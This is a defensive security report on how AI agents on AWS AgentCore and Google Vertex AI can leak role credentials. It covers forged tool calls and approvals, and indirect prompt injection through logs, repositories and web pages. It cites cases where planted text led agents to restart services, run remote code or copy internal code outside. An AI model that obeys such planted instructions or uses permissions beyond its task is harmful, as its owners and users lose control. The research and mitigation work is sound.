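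BeyondTrust also reached execution roles through two other AgentCore tools, the code interpreter and a managed browser that agents use to visit websites. Owners can create either tool without a role, in which case an attacker has no role permissions to gain, but a runtime or harness must have a role.

AWS presents this access as part of the design. It compares root in a session to root on a customer's own rented virtual machine and states that "the IAM permission is the access gate" (IAM is AWS's system of identities and permissions). If so, whoever grants Ben that permission has in effect given him the agent's role.

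### Default roles that reach every agent

The AgentCore starter toolkit, AWS's command-line program for deploying agents, used to create a broad rule similar to the one in the five-agent example. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit could create an agent's execution role automatically or use an existing one that the developer named.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the automatically created role covered much more than the agent it was for. An agent with this role could:

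- invoke any other agent in the account;
- run code in any code interpreter, under that interpreter's role;
- read and alter any agent's memory, where AgentCore keeps its conversations;
- download any container image in the account, meaning the packaged code and files from which an agent or other program runs.

If a company deployed five agents this way, each agent got permissions over the other four, whether or not it needed them. To exploit these permissions, an attacker first had to take control of one agent. Unit 42 then combined two of the permissions. The compromised agent's role could read another agent's memory only with the memory identifier, which was hard to guess. But the role could also download the other agent's container image, which contained the identifier. The attacker could therefore read or change the conversations of an agent that had never communicated with the compromised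 one.

BeyondTrust (2026) found that the toolkit's documented default role could also read every storage bucket in the account and every password or key in AWS's secrets store, and had full access to DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Other published examples used the same role, so developers could have adopted it without using the toolkit. Mitigant, another security company, reproduces the escalation in *AgentCore or AgentSore* with two agents in one account, giving the attacker's agent the toolkit's role.

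Unit 42 reported its findings on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS agreed that the roles did not follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to the documentation. It now directs developers to a newer command-line program and gives the same warning about the policies that program creates.

According to SC Media, the excessive default permissions that Zenity Labs reported in December 2025 persisted until at least September 2026, when AWS dealt with them. The example execution role in AWS's current documentation doesn't let an agent invoke other agents or read their memories, but it still lets an agent download any container image in the same account and region. An owner who copies the role unchanged therefore exposes other agents' code.

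### Creating an agent to obtain its role

Ben may not need an existing agent if he can create one. To attach a role to a new agent, he needs an AWS permission called PassRole that covers that role. If he has PassRole for a powerful role, and can also create an agent and run commands in it, he can create an agent with that role and take the role's credentials.

According to BeyondTrust, using an existing agent takes fewer permissions than creating one, but the caller gets only the role the agent's owner chose. A caller who creates an agent can choose any role they can pass to AgentCore. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* describes this second route as escalation to any role that trusts the AgentCore service.

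This route bypasses restrictions on the agent that already uses the role. Even if the operations agent's policy explicitly denies Ben access, he can attach that agent's execution role to an agent of his own, where the denial doesn't apply. If Ben has PassRole and can create and use an agent, the company's map should therefore show an arrow from him to every role he can pass.

AWS's full-access policy gives Ben most of what he needs. According to AWS, it allows every AgentCore action and lets its holder pass any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. The AWS console automatically creates execution roles with such names, and BeyondTrust warns that customers often add permissions to them. If the operations agent has one of these roles, the policy gives Ben a way to gain all six of the agent's permissions.

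A role's trust policy can prevent this. AWS's template lets any AgentCore resource in the account and region use the role, but the owner can name one runtime instead, which AWS recommends when the owner knows which runtime it is. An agent that Ben creates then could not use the role. BeyondTrust gives another reason to restrict the role. A gateway's role may need permission to read passwords, and under the template that role could also be given to a code interpreter, which doesn't need them.

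### Google's service agents

The right to change an agent's code can also be enough to gain its permissions, as researchers found on Google's Vertex AI. Agents there run by default under a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can work in a customer's project.

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe two ways to gain an agent's permissions, which they tested for the security company XM Cyber. The first required permission to update an agent on Agent Engine. They put their own code in one of the agent's tools, a currency converter, and it ran the next time the agent used the tool. The code gave them control of the machine and access to the service agent's credentials. With those credentials, they could read the agent's chat sessions, its memories and the files in the project's storage. They didn't need any storage permissions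 of their own, because Google accepted the new code from a public storage area in any account.

The second route started from the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only. It used Ray on Vertex AI, which runs machine-learning work on clusters of machines, and involved no AI agent. Google's console showed users with this role a link that opened a root shell on the cluster's main machine. From there, Shparaga and Hasson could take another service agent's credentials and use them to read and change data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. That service agent's role also included permission to obtain credentials for other accounts, but the token's scope did not allow this.

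Google told them that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything.

Unit 42 examined Agent Engine too, in *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that revealed the service agent's credentials, and these gave them read access to all the storage in the customer's project. They needed permission to deploy an agent, although a customer might also deploy a malicious agent that somebody else had shared.

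They also let Unit 42 download Google's private container images that form the core of the service, which ordinary customer accounts couldn't open. Unit 42 learned the name of a restricted Google storage area but couldn't get into it. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. This was a weakness, but the scopes alone didn't let the agent read anything in those services, because it would have needed further permissions that Google doesn't grant by default.

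Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts, and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process that Unit 42 used. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent a service agent from altering the images that other customers' agents depend on. Altering them would have been much worse than reading them.

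### Unsafe defaults or documented behaviour?

The researchers and the providers mostly agree about what happens. They disagree about who should have prevented it.

| Route | What the person needs | What they gain | Provider's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore code interpreter | Permission to start a session and submit code | The interpreter's role | Expected behaviour |
| AgentCore command | The command permission | The agent's role | Documented; the permission is the control |
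| AgentCore toolkit role | Control of one agent | Access to other agents, their memories and their code | For development and testing only |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine | Permission to deploy or update an agent | The default service agent's permissions | Working as intended; customers can supply a narrower account |
| Ray on Vertex AI | The Viewer role | A service agent's permissions, within the token's scope | Working as intended |

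The researchers call these defaults unsafe. A developer who follows the quickest setup gets a powerful role without choosing it, and may keep it when a trial becomes a product. On this view, providers should start every agent with a narrow role and let the customer add to it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, agrees in *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), which calls the XM Cyber finding a high-severity vulnerability.

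The providers say that the services are meant to work this way and that customers are responsible for configuring them safely. A program needs credentials to do its work, so anyone who can run a program in the same place can use those credentials too. The customer decides who may run programs there and what the role permits. In the providers' favor, they can't know in advance which files an agent will need, and an agent with too narrow a role would fail the first time a developer tried it.

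Much depends on what a customer could have known when granting the permission. AWS has a good case on commands, because the permission's name refers to them and the documentation explains what they can reach. Google's case on the Viewer role is much weaker, because an administrator who assigns a read-only role has no reason to expect that it includes full control of a machine. AWS added its toolkit warning after Unit 42's report and published its page on credentials after Sonrai's, so customers who had set up their agents earlier could not have read either.

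Providers have also changed behaviour they had defended. BeyondTrust told AWS in September 2025 that code in a sandboxed interpreter could send data out through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. AWS gave the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 but decided in December not to fix it, and stated publicly that its services were "operating as expected". AWS closed this route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

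AWS does acknowledge a flaw when one of its own checks fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes a function in AgentCore's software library that installs packages in a code interpreter. The function failed to reject package names that contained commands, so someone who could influence the name could run code and reach the interpreter's credentials. AWS issued a fix, and when BeyondTrust bypassed it, AWS issued another in version 1.18.1. Both flaws received CVE numbers. The attacker gets the same credentials as in Sonrai's tests, but without having been given permission to run code. That difference helps determine who must fix each problem.

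Sonrai, BeyondTrust, Palo Alto Networks and XM Cyber all sell security products, and names like "Agent God Mode", which Unit 42 gave the toolkit problem, help attract attention. The providers have an interest too, because changing documentation costs them less than a redesign. AWS's own pages confirm that any code in the virtual machine can read the role's credentials, so the technical findings don't depend on trusting the vendors. It is much harder to judge how many companies are exposed, because the researchers demonstrated what was possible in test environments and did not measure how many customers run agents with these default roles in production.

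### Older routes through virtual machines and functions

Sonrai writes that gaining permissions through the identities of machines and programs is "nothing new" on AWS. Someone who can run code on a virtual machine has long been able to use that machine's role, and someone who can create a machine with a powerful role can gain that role's permissions by doing so. BeyondTrust considers AgentCore's design the same as that of EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, except that AgentCore has four ways in. Hacking the Cloud, a reference on attacks against cloud services, lists the AgentCore route alongside older ones that use PassRole.

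The division of blame between cloud provider and customer also predates agents. An engineer at FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, found that EC2 Auto Scaling, a service that adds and removes virtual machines, did not check PassRole for one of its operations. FINRA describes this as a vulnerability and discusses the fix. If the check works but the customer has granted PassRole too widely, the same escalation is normally the customer's mistake.

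An ordinary cloud function runs code that its owner wrote, and changing that code takes a separate permission. With an agent's code interpreter, the person who invokes it supplies the code, so permission to invoke it gives them all the permissions of the interpreter's role. An administrator used to functions might therefore treat "invoke" as a minor permission.

Agents also use the arrows between roles more than ordinary programs do. In an ordinary program, an unnecessary permission to call another service may sit unused for years unless someone takes over the program. An agent chooses its own calls, so it might use any permission it has a tool for. The broad rule in the five-agent example would be careless for ordinary programs too, but Ben would have to break into one of them to benefit, whereas he can start by simply asking an agent.

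Companies can't rely on scanning tools to find all these routes. Datadog Security Labs collected 65 ways to escalate privileges on AWS and found that the open-source tools it evaluated missed 27 of them, or 42%. Some of the undocumented routes were close variations on known ones, such as using a newer operation that attaches a role in almost the same way as an older one. AgentCore added several such operations in little more than a year, so a tool that checks only virtual machines and functions may report that Ben can't escalate his privileges when he can do so through an agent.

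## How can forged or planted instructions reach an agent's tools?

If the company lets Ben invoke the operations agent, he can send it messages, but the model is supposed to choose the tool calls. A caller can bypass the model by forging a tool call, which the runtime then executes. Someone can also plant text where the agent will read it, causing the model to produce a tool call that neither the caller nor the owner wanted.

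### Where a runtime finds its tool calls

A model retains nothing between turns, so the runtime sends it the whole conversation each time. Each entry in this message history can contain text, a tool call the model produced, or the result a tool returned.

An agent sometimes has to pause between producing a tool call and executing it, for example while it waits for someone to approve a restart. When it resumes, the runtime can take the pending call from the stored history and execute it without running the model again. This is safe if only the runtime can write the history, but if a caller can write part of it, the runtime needs proof that the model produced the call.

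Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, found this proof missing in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers. They presented the findings under the name CoreBreak at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in several of the attacks the model never ran. An attacker could do only what the agent's tools already allowed, but what an attacker needed to start varied widely between attacks.

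| Product | What the attacker needed | What the product failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: AgentCore harness | Permission to invoke the harness | Whether the model had produced the tool call |
| Google: ADK approvals | A way to write to the session's history | Whether the approval matched a call that needed one |
| Google: ADK resumable mode | A way to submit a user message containing a tool call | Whether the user or the model had written the call |
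| Vercel: Codex and OpenCode packages | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | Whether the request matched a call from the model |

The vendors do not say in their advisories whether anyone exploited these flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi sent working demonstrations to the vendors and have not published them.

### AWS: a tool call in the caller's message

The AWS flaw was in the managed harness, the ready-made agent loop that AWS hosts. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an authenticated user could end a request with a tool call, and the harness could execute it without running the model.

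Suppose the operations agent ran on this harness, and its owner had instructed the model never to restart a service for an analyst. Ben could still have named the restart tool and chosen a service to restart, because his request would never have reached the model. If the owner had given the harness only tools for reading logs and metrics, Ben would have gained nothing by doing this.

The flaw let callers choose the exact tool and arguments, which removed whatever protection the model and its filters provided. It arguably gave callers no new access, since AWS warns that anyone who passes the harness's access check can reach its tools. But an ordinary caller has to get the model to call a tool, and may also have to get past a content filter. AWS treated the flaw as a vulnerability and scored it 8.6 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0.

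AWS fixed the harness by 31 July 2026, and customers did not need to install anything. The service now rejects every request whose final message contains a call to any tool.

Callers can still return tool results, because some tools run in the caller's own application. When the model calls a tool in Ana's application to look up a support ticket, the harness stores the call. It accepts the application's result only if the result matches a stored call from the same session. This check proves that the model requested the lookup, but the application could still return false information about the ticket.

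### The disagreement over Strands

Techzine's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents* reports that the harness runs on Strands Agents, AWS's open-source framework for building agents. Developers can also use Strands in their own applications, which AWS's fix to the harness doesn't protect.

If the latest message contains a tool call, the Python version of Strands skips the model and executes the call. This is deliberate, and a comment in the code reads "Skip model invocation if the latest message contains ToolUse". In April, a contributor warned that outsiders could use this shortcut to reach tools and proposed removing it, but the project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. The shortcut was still there when The Hacker News checked on 5 August.

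Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that this behaviour is the customer's responsibility. AWS did not issue a separate CVE for Strands, but it documented the behaviour in Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, where it tells developers to build the history from their own application and not from anything a caller can influence.

If an application has to accept history from outside, its developer should remove messages from the end until the last one contains no tool calls. Removing one message may not be enough, because the message before it may also contain a tool call.

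AWS's argument is reasonable, because a library can't tell who wrote the messages an application passes to it. Many applications also accept only a typed question and keep the history on their own server, so an outsider has nowhere to insert a tool call. In the managed harness, however, AWS itself ran the code that received outside requests.

But a developer who accepts structured messages, as AWS's own harness did, will recreate the flaw unless they know about the warning. The code has a separate branch for restoring a tool call that the agent stored before an interruption, so AWS could probably restrict the general shortcut without losing that feature, although some applications may rely on the shortcut in other ways. Turning it off by default would protect developers who never read the documentation.

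When owners run their own agent code on AgentCore Runtime, AWS does not check for forged tool calls, so their code must confirm that the prompt is plain text, or remove any tool calls, before passing the input to a framework.

Removing tool calls does not stop someone from forging tool results. Suppose an application lets Ben supply part of the history, and he adds a forged result to claim that the database has crashed and Ana has approved a restart. The model runs normally, but it bases its next tool call on the forged result.

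### Google: forged approvals

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, lets a developer require a person's approval for a sensitive tool, such as one that reimburses expenses. The library holds the call until somebody answers. In ADK for Python before version 2.5.0, an attacker who could add events to the session's history could forge that answer.

NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three checks that ADK lacked until Google's fix added them. ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the running agent, that the tool required approval, or that the approved arguments matched those of the original call. Without the last check, an approval for a reimbursement could carry a different amount from the original call.

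Google scored this flaw at 9.3, assuming that an attacker needs no privileges. That assumption fits an application that lets strangers write to the history, for instance by accepting the whole conversation from a user's browser. The risk is much lower if only the application's own server can write the history.

The new checks also depend on that history. An attacker who could add both an approval and an event in the model's name might be able to forge a matching pair, so developers still need to protect the history after they upgrade.

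Ingber and Ivgi found another problem in ADK's resumable mode, which lets an agent continue an interrupted run. ADK accepted tool calls written into a user's messages and could then execute them. It now rejects such messages. Both fixes arrived in version 2.5.0 on 16 July 2026, but only the forged-approval flaw has a CVE number. The researchers say this is because resumable mode is newer and off by default. A company that checks only the CVE list could therefore miss the resumable-mode flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists the approval flaw as affecting ADK versions as early as 0.1.0.

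### Vercel: code inside the sandbox

The flaws in Vercel's packages required an attacker to be much closer to the agent. The affected packages connect applications to two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, but some of its tools run outside it on the host machine, where they may look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. A relay passes requests from the sandbox to those tools.

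The relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Malicious code in the sandbox could include that path in its own command line and use the host's tools without any call from the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* gives malicious dependencies and build scripts as examples of such code. The attack worked only on Linux, during an active session with at least one host tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same weakness in the OpenCode package.

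Vercel removed the path check. The relay now accepts a request only if its tool and input match a tool call that the relay's own software has observed from the model. Each authorisation works once and soon expires. Vercel published the fixes on 10 July 2026 in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The CVE description for the Codex package names the OpenCode package by mistake, so owners who search by name may not find it.

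Vercel's flaws scored 6.3, lower than the others, partly because the attacker must already have code on the machine. That requirement is fairly easy to meet with a coding agent, which routinely downloads packages written by strangers and runs their installation scripts.

### Planted text and unlisted callers

An attacker can lead the model to produce a tool call instead of forging one. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a document, log or web page that steers an agent when the agent reads it. The attacker then acts as a caller who isn't on the access list, and the runtime never checks their identity because the text arrives as data during someone else's session.

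Suppose the web shop's logs record what customers type into the search box, and a shopper types an instruction to restart the database. Ana later asks the operations agent why the checkout page is slow. The agent reads the logs, so the model receives the shopper's instruction along with Ana's question. If the model follows that instruction, the runtime executes a genuine tool call, and the company's records show that the agent was working for Ana.

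An owner who wants to know who could steer an agent therefore has to count writers as well as callers. Let Callers(A) be everyone who may invoke agent A, Sources(A) everything the agent reads, and Writers(s) everyone who can put text into source s:

Steer(A) = Callers(A) ∪ {w : w is in Writers(s) for some s in Sources(A)}

The operations agent has two callers, Ana and Ben, but its logs may contain text from every visitor to the shop. If the company gives it a tool for reading web pages, Steer(A) also includes anyone who publishes a page the agent might open.

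Limiting the agent to its caller's permissions reduces the damage but does not stop planted instructions from reaching its tools. The shopper's text can still cause a restart during Ana's session, because Ana is allowed to restart services and the repair task needs that permission.

Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated the problem with a coding agent on 25 June 2026. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that the team prepared a code repository with no obvious malicious code, so a developer who inspected it first could have found nothing alarming. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed what looked like routine setup steps, it could fetch and run code from elsewhere that gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine.

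The 0DIN demonstration worked without a forged tool call, but a planted instruction can also make one possible. If instructions in a repository lead a coding agent to install a malicious package, that package becomes the untrusted code that the Vercel attack required.

An owner can also deliberately set up an agent to load text that other people wrote. The AgentCore harness can load "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts, from file storage or a code repository when a caller invokes it. The harness doesn't vet them, so anyone with write access to the repository can give the agent instructions, even if they aren't allowed to invoke it.

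### Evidence and authority

A filter that removed every instruction from what an agent reads would also remove much that the agent needs, such as the steps in a repair manual or a list of tasks that a manager wants it to complete.

Zhou and Zhang propose judging a source by which decisions it may influence. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The directory entry is evidence for a choice the user has already permitted. Copying in Bob would be a new disclosure, and nobody has given the document's writer the right to approve one.

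Even when a company limits what a source can write, it has to establish that the input comes from someone entitled to give it. Suppose a workflow lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft may leave the company. The source can no longer insert a long instruction, but a "yes" may still release confidential data.

A company can authorize an agent in advance to act on a manager's task list, perhaps only for a fixed set of actions such as reading metrics and opening tickets. If the manager then added a restart to the list, the agent would need separate approval for it.

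### Why the model can't be the only safeguard

An instruction in the system prompt, the owner's standing text for the model, has no effect if an attacker bypasses the model. Otherwise, the instruction may help, but the model may follow other text in its input instead.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each planted text has probability p of steering the model, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n texts succeeds is:

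1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resisted 99 out of 100 planted instructions and each attempt were independent, it would have a 63% chance of following at least one in a set of 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail on the same wording every time or never. But a shopper who can write one line to a log can usually write a hundred, and can vary them. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests examine both what an agent did and what it could still do without authorisation. An agent that resists every attack in a test may still hold a permission that one successful attack would expose.

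Tool calls therefore also need a check after the model generates them and before the tool runs. AWS describes a hook, code that Strands runs before each tool call, that inspects the arguments and can cancel the call. AWS notes that model-level filters leave this gap because the model has already generated the arguments by then. The check has to cover calls that the runtime resumes after a pause, since both flaws in Google's ADK arose there. The cloud platform then still checks the execution role, so a forged or misguided restart fails if the role can't restart anything.

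### Binding an approval to one call

For a risky action, the runtime can require an approval that covers one exact tool call. Suppose the model proposes restarting the checkout service while it works for Ana:

1. The runtime records the session, the tool, its arguments and a number that identifies this call.
2. It shows Ana the action and the service it affects, in words that match the recorded call.
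3. Ana approves, and the runtime ties her approval to the record, with a time limit.
4. Just before execution, the runtime compares the call with the record. If they match and nobody has used the approval, it marks the approval as used and executes the call.

If the approval passes through Ana's browser on its way back, the runtime also needs to detect tampering. It can compute a signature with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, and a secret key k that stays on the server:

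signature = HMAC(k, session, call number, tool, arguments, expiry)

If someone changes "checkout" to "database", the signature no longer matches, and nobody can feasibly compute a new one without k. Vercel added signed approvals to its AI SDK after a separate report, which it credits to Anthropic's security team and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The SDK can also recheck a tool's inputs before it resumes. The signatures are off by default, so developers have to turn them on.

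Vercel's one-time authorisations for its coding packages follow the same principle, but they prove only that the model made the call. If a planted instruction misled the model, the call is still authentic, so the relay accepts it. Ana's approval adds a person's judgement, provided she has enough information to notice that the restart makes no sense. The runtime also has to confirm that the approval comes from her, because otherwise a requester could approve his own action, as Costello did with ServiceNow's agent.

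### What a matching call can hide

A tool can change after Ana approves it. Zhou and Zhang consider a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The call still matches the approval, but it now discloses data that Ana never agreed to share. They suggest that each tool come with an explicit description of what it can read, send and change, which the company can compare with the approved policy. The check will miss any effect that the description omits, so somebody has to keep the description accurate.

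A restriction can also disappear on the way to the service that acts. If Ana permits the agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent receives a credential that permits sending any mail, the mail service will accept a message to Bob. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects those allow. Described in the same terms, these effects must all fall within what the policy allows:

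E(M(P)) ⊆ Allowed(P)

A message to Bob is outside Allowed(P), even though the credential is valid. To prevent it, the mail service or something in front of it must check the recipient and the content.

Several correct calls can together exceed what a person approved. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the task to two other agents, each permitted to buy one. Each purchase matches an approval, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system needs a shared count, and it must check and reserve the remaining item in one indivisible step. If it does these separately, both agents may find the item available before either reserves it.

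Retries cause a similar problem. If a purchase times out, the agent may not know whether the seller completed it. A one-time approval means the agent must ask before repeating the same call, but the user may approve a second purchase thinking the first one failed. A fixed identifier lets the seller recognise a repeat, unless the agent has since changed its plan and split the order or switched to another tool.

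An approval may also lapse while a call waits. A check just before execution catches this, but cancelling the approval after the agent has sent the request doesn't cancel the purchase. The workflow should then treat the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms what happened.

Exact approvals could also interrupt Ana twelve times during a repair that takes twelve tool calls, and she may soon approve without reading. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out one decision, so that Ana could, for example, give one approval for restarting the checkout service and running the checks that follow. But a broader approval also lets a planted instruction trigger more actions without a new approval.

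## How can an agent's permissions be cut to what its task needs?

Ana only has to judge actions that the operations agent can take. If the agent's role can't delete storage, she won't receive requests to delete it, and a planted instruction to delete it will fail. The company can remove such permissions with ordinary cloud settings. Limits that depend on the task, or on what the agent has already done, need a component that checks each tool call.

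Most identities hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. AWS considers least privilege at least as important for agents as for older systems, because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people.

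### Cutting the execution role

The company can start by giving each agent its own role. If five agents share one role, each has every permission that any of them needs. A separate role can still be too broad if it lets the agent reach the other agents, as the starter toolkit's default roles did when Unit 42 examined them.

The owner can then replace wildcards with named resources. Suppose the company runs twelve services. A role that may restart "any service" can restart all twelve, plus any added later. If the agent only repairs the web shop's checkout, the owner can limit the role to that service.

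A company can use separate agents for reading and changing things. A diagnostic agent needs only logs and metrics, which both Ana and Ben may read, so both can call it. A repair agent can restart services, and only Ana may call it. Ben's question about a late report then cannot lead to a restart, and the company doesn't have to calculate anyone's permissions during a session. But this fails if the diagnostic agent can send the repair agent arbitrary text, because text from Ben or a shopper could reach the repair agent along with the diagnosis.

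Some tools need no role at all, such as a code interpreter that only adds up spreadsheets.

Developers can use a tool that reads a program's code to find out which permissions it needs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot, which writes a policy from the code using fixed rules, without an AI model. AWS warns that the tool is designed to prioritise a working program over the smallest set of permissions. An owner can use the policy as a first draft and then remove any permissions the program's tests don't need.

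Even a well-trimmed role has to cover every task the agent might do. AWS states that an execution role applies to all of the agent's operations and that the runtime's settings can't narrow it for one invocation. The agent's code can narrow it, though, by asking AWS for temporary credentials with a session policy attached. These credentials permit only what both the role and the session policy allow:

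Priv(session) = Priv(role) ∩ Policy(session)

The code can also obtain different credentials for each tool, so that the log tool can only read logs. This limits the damage from a faulty tool or a badly chosen argument. It protects much less against hostile code in the virtual machine, because that code can still fetch the role's original credentials. Permissions too dangerous to leave in the virtual machine belong with a service outside it.

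In October 2026 AWS added another way to divide the access that a shared role gives. On the newer version of the runtime, a single policy on the role can restrict each session to its own data, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. For the customer-service agent whose two tenants share a role, this could stop an Example Corp session from accessing an AnyCompany session's files. The application still has to ensure that the two tenants never share a session.

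### Limits on individual tool calls

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose credential allows far more than its task requires. The assistant connects to GitHub, where developers store code, using an older type of access token that lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

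An owner can limit an agent at several points between the list of tools and the result of a call. The table shows these limits for the operations agent as it works on a slow checkout page.

| What the owner limits | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model is offered | Logs, metrics and restart, but no deletion | A forged call to a tool that the model was never offered |
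| Whether a tool may run at this step | Restart only after reading current metrics | A restart in the right order for the wrong reason |
| Which arguments it may have | The checkout service only | A restart of the right service during a sale |
| How much data returns to the model | The last hour of checkout logs, without customers' details | Planted text in the lines that remain |
| What a sub-agent receives | Permission to read metrics for one disk | A misleading answer from the sub-agent |

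Removing a powerful tool from the list also prevents the model from choosing it needlessly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases although a weaker one would have been enough. However, a removed tool may still run if somebody forges a call to it, so the runtime has to refuse the call as well.

The list of tools can also grow without the owner's involvement. AWS's managed harness now comes with built-in tools for web retrieval, file access and handing work to sub-agents, and AWS may change these defaults. In its release notes, AWS tells owners who need a fixed set of tools to list each one by name.

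Since September 2026, owners of a managed harness have been able to control individual steps by attaching their own function, which runs before each tool call and returns "allow" or "deny". The harness can also send a notification at the same point, but this doesn't delay the call, so an owner who sets up only notifications will learn about an unwanted restart without preventing it.

A test by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, shows why arguments need to be checked closely. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories, that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for an outside repository that they controlled, and it copied sensitive internal code there. The company had approved GitHub, which hosted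 the testers' repository, as a destination. A rule that approved only the company's own GitHub account would have stopped the copy.

A name can also refer to the wrong service, for example if somebody has pointed the label "checkout" at a different one. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ZTAC, that identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow the request. It then checks, at the moment of use, that the operation reaches that object.

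The owner has to restrict data before the model reads it, because after that only the model's behavior keeps it from the user. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists. They advise companies to limit each query to what the user may see and to filter the results before they enter the model's context. If Ben can't open a record in the ordinary application, an agent working for him shouldn't be able to fetch it either.

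### A policy engine outside the model

A component outside the model has to enforce these limits. This component, called a policy engine, allows or denies each request by fixed rules. The runtime, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, sends the engine a description of each proposed tool call and executes the call only if the engine allows it.

Rittenhouse and Johnson want the engine to refuse every tool call that no rule permits, which they call the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. They reason that this check still works when a planted instruction has misled the model, whereas instructions in a prompt can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They also require a person to decide on actions with serious consequences, however confident the model appears.

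AWS's *Agentic security*, its account of the guidance, adds that no single component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Otherwise, text planted in the untrusted content could lead the agent to collect private data and send it out. A policy engine can enforce this separation by blocking an agent that reads web pages from sending email.

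AWS has an interest in this advice because it sells a policy engine and created the policy language Cedar. The guidance names Cedar and Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, as ways to follow the advice. But Surapani and colleagues, whose review excludes vendors' marketing, also conclude that authorisation belongs at each tool call. They derive this from complete mediation, an older principle under which a system checks every access instead of trusting a program once at the start.

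A Cedar rule has three parts, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The effect is either permit or forbid. The scope names the principal, the action and the resource. The condition adds further requirements, such as a maximum refund amount. The rules combine like the access policies on an agent. AWS explains that a request is refused unless a rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding the request overrides any rule permitting it.

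### One rule and three calls

The company could write this rule for the operations agent, in plain pseudocode:

```
PERMIT  restarting a service
WHEN    the caller is in the group "on-call engineers"
AND     the service is "checkout"
```

Suppose there are no other rules about restarts.

1. Ana asks why the checkout page is slow. The agent finds that the service has run out of memory, and the model proposes restarting it. Ana is an on-call engineer and the service is "checkout", so the engine allows the call.
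2. Later in the same session, the agent reads a log line in which a shopper has planted an instruction to restart the database. The model follows it. The caller is still Ana, but the service is "database". No rule permits that, so the engine denies the call.
3. Ben asks the same question as Ana, and the model proposes the same restart. Ben isn't in the group, so the engine denies the call. The agent can still tell him what it found and suggest that he contact an on-call engineer.

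If the shopper had written "checkout" instead of "database", the engine would have allowed the second call. The rule limits what a misled model can do during Ana's session, but it doesn't detect that the model was misled.

The company can add a rule that forbids all restarts while an engineer is repairing a service. Because a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, nobody has to edit the original rule. But the engine then needs a reliable record of which repairs are under way, and the new rule won't block restarts if an engineer forgets to register a repair.

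The rule also depends on the engine being able to identify the caller as Ana. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that rules can match either the identity in a login token or an AWS role. If the operations agent contacts the gateway under its own role, the request looks the same whether the agent is working for Ana or for Ben. The company would have to pass each user's token to the gateway so that the engine could distinguish between them.

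### Policy in AgentCore

AgentCore has offered such an engine to all customers since 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the owner stores Cedar rules in an engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. A security team can then change the rules without editing the agent's code, so the agent's developers don't also have to decide what it may do.

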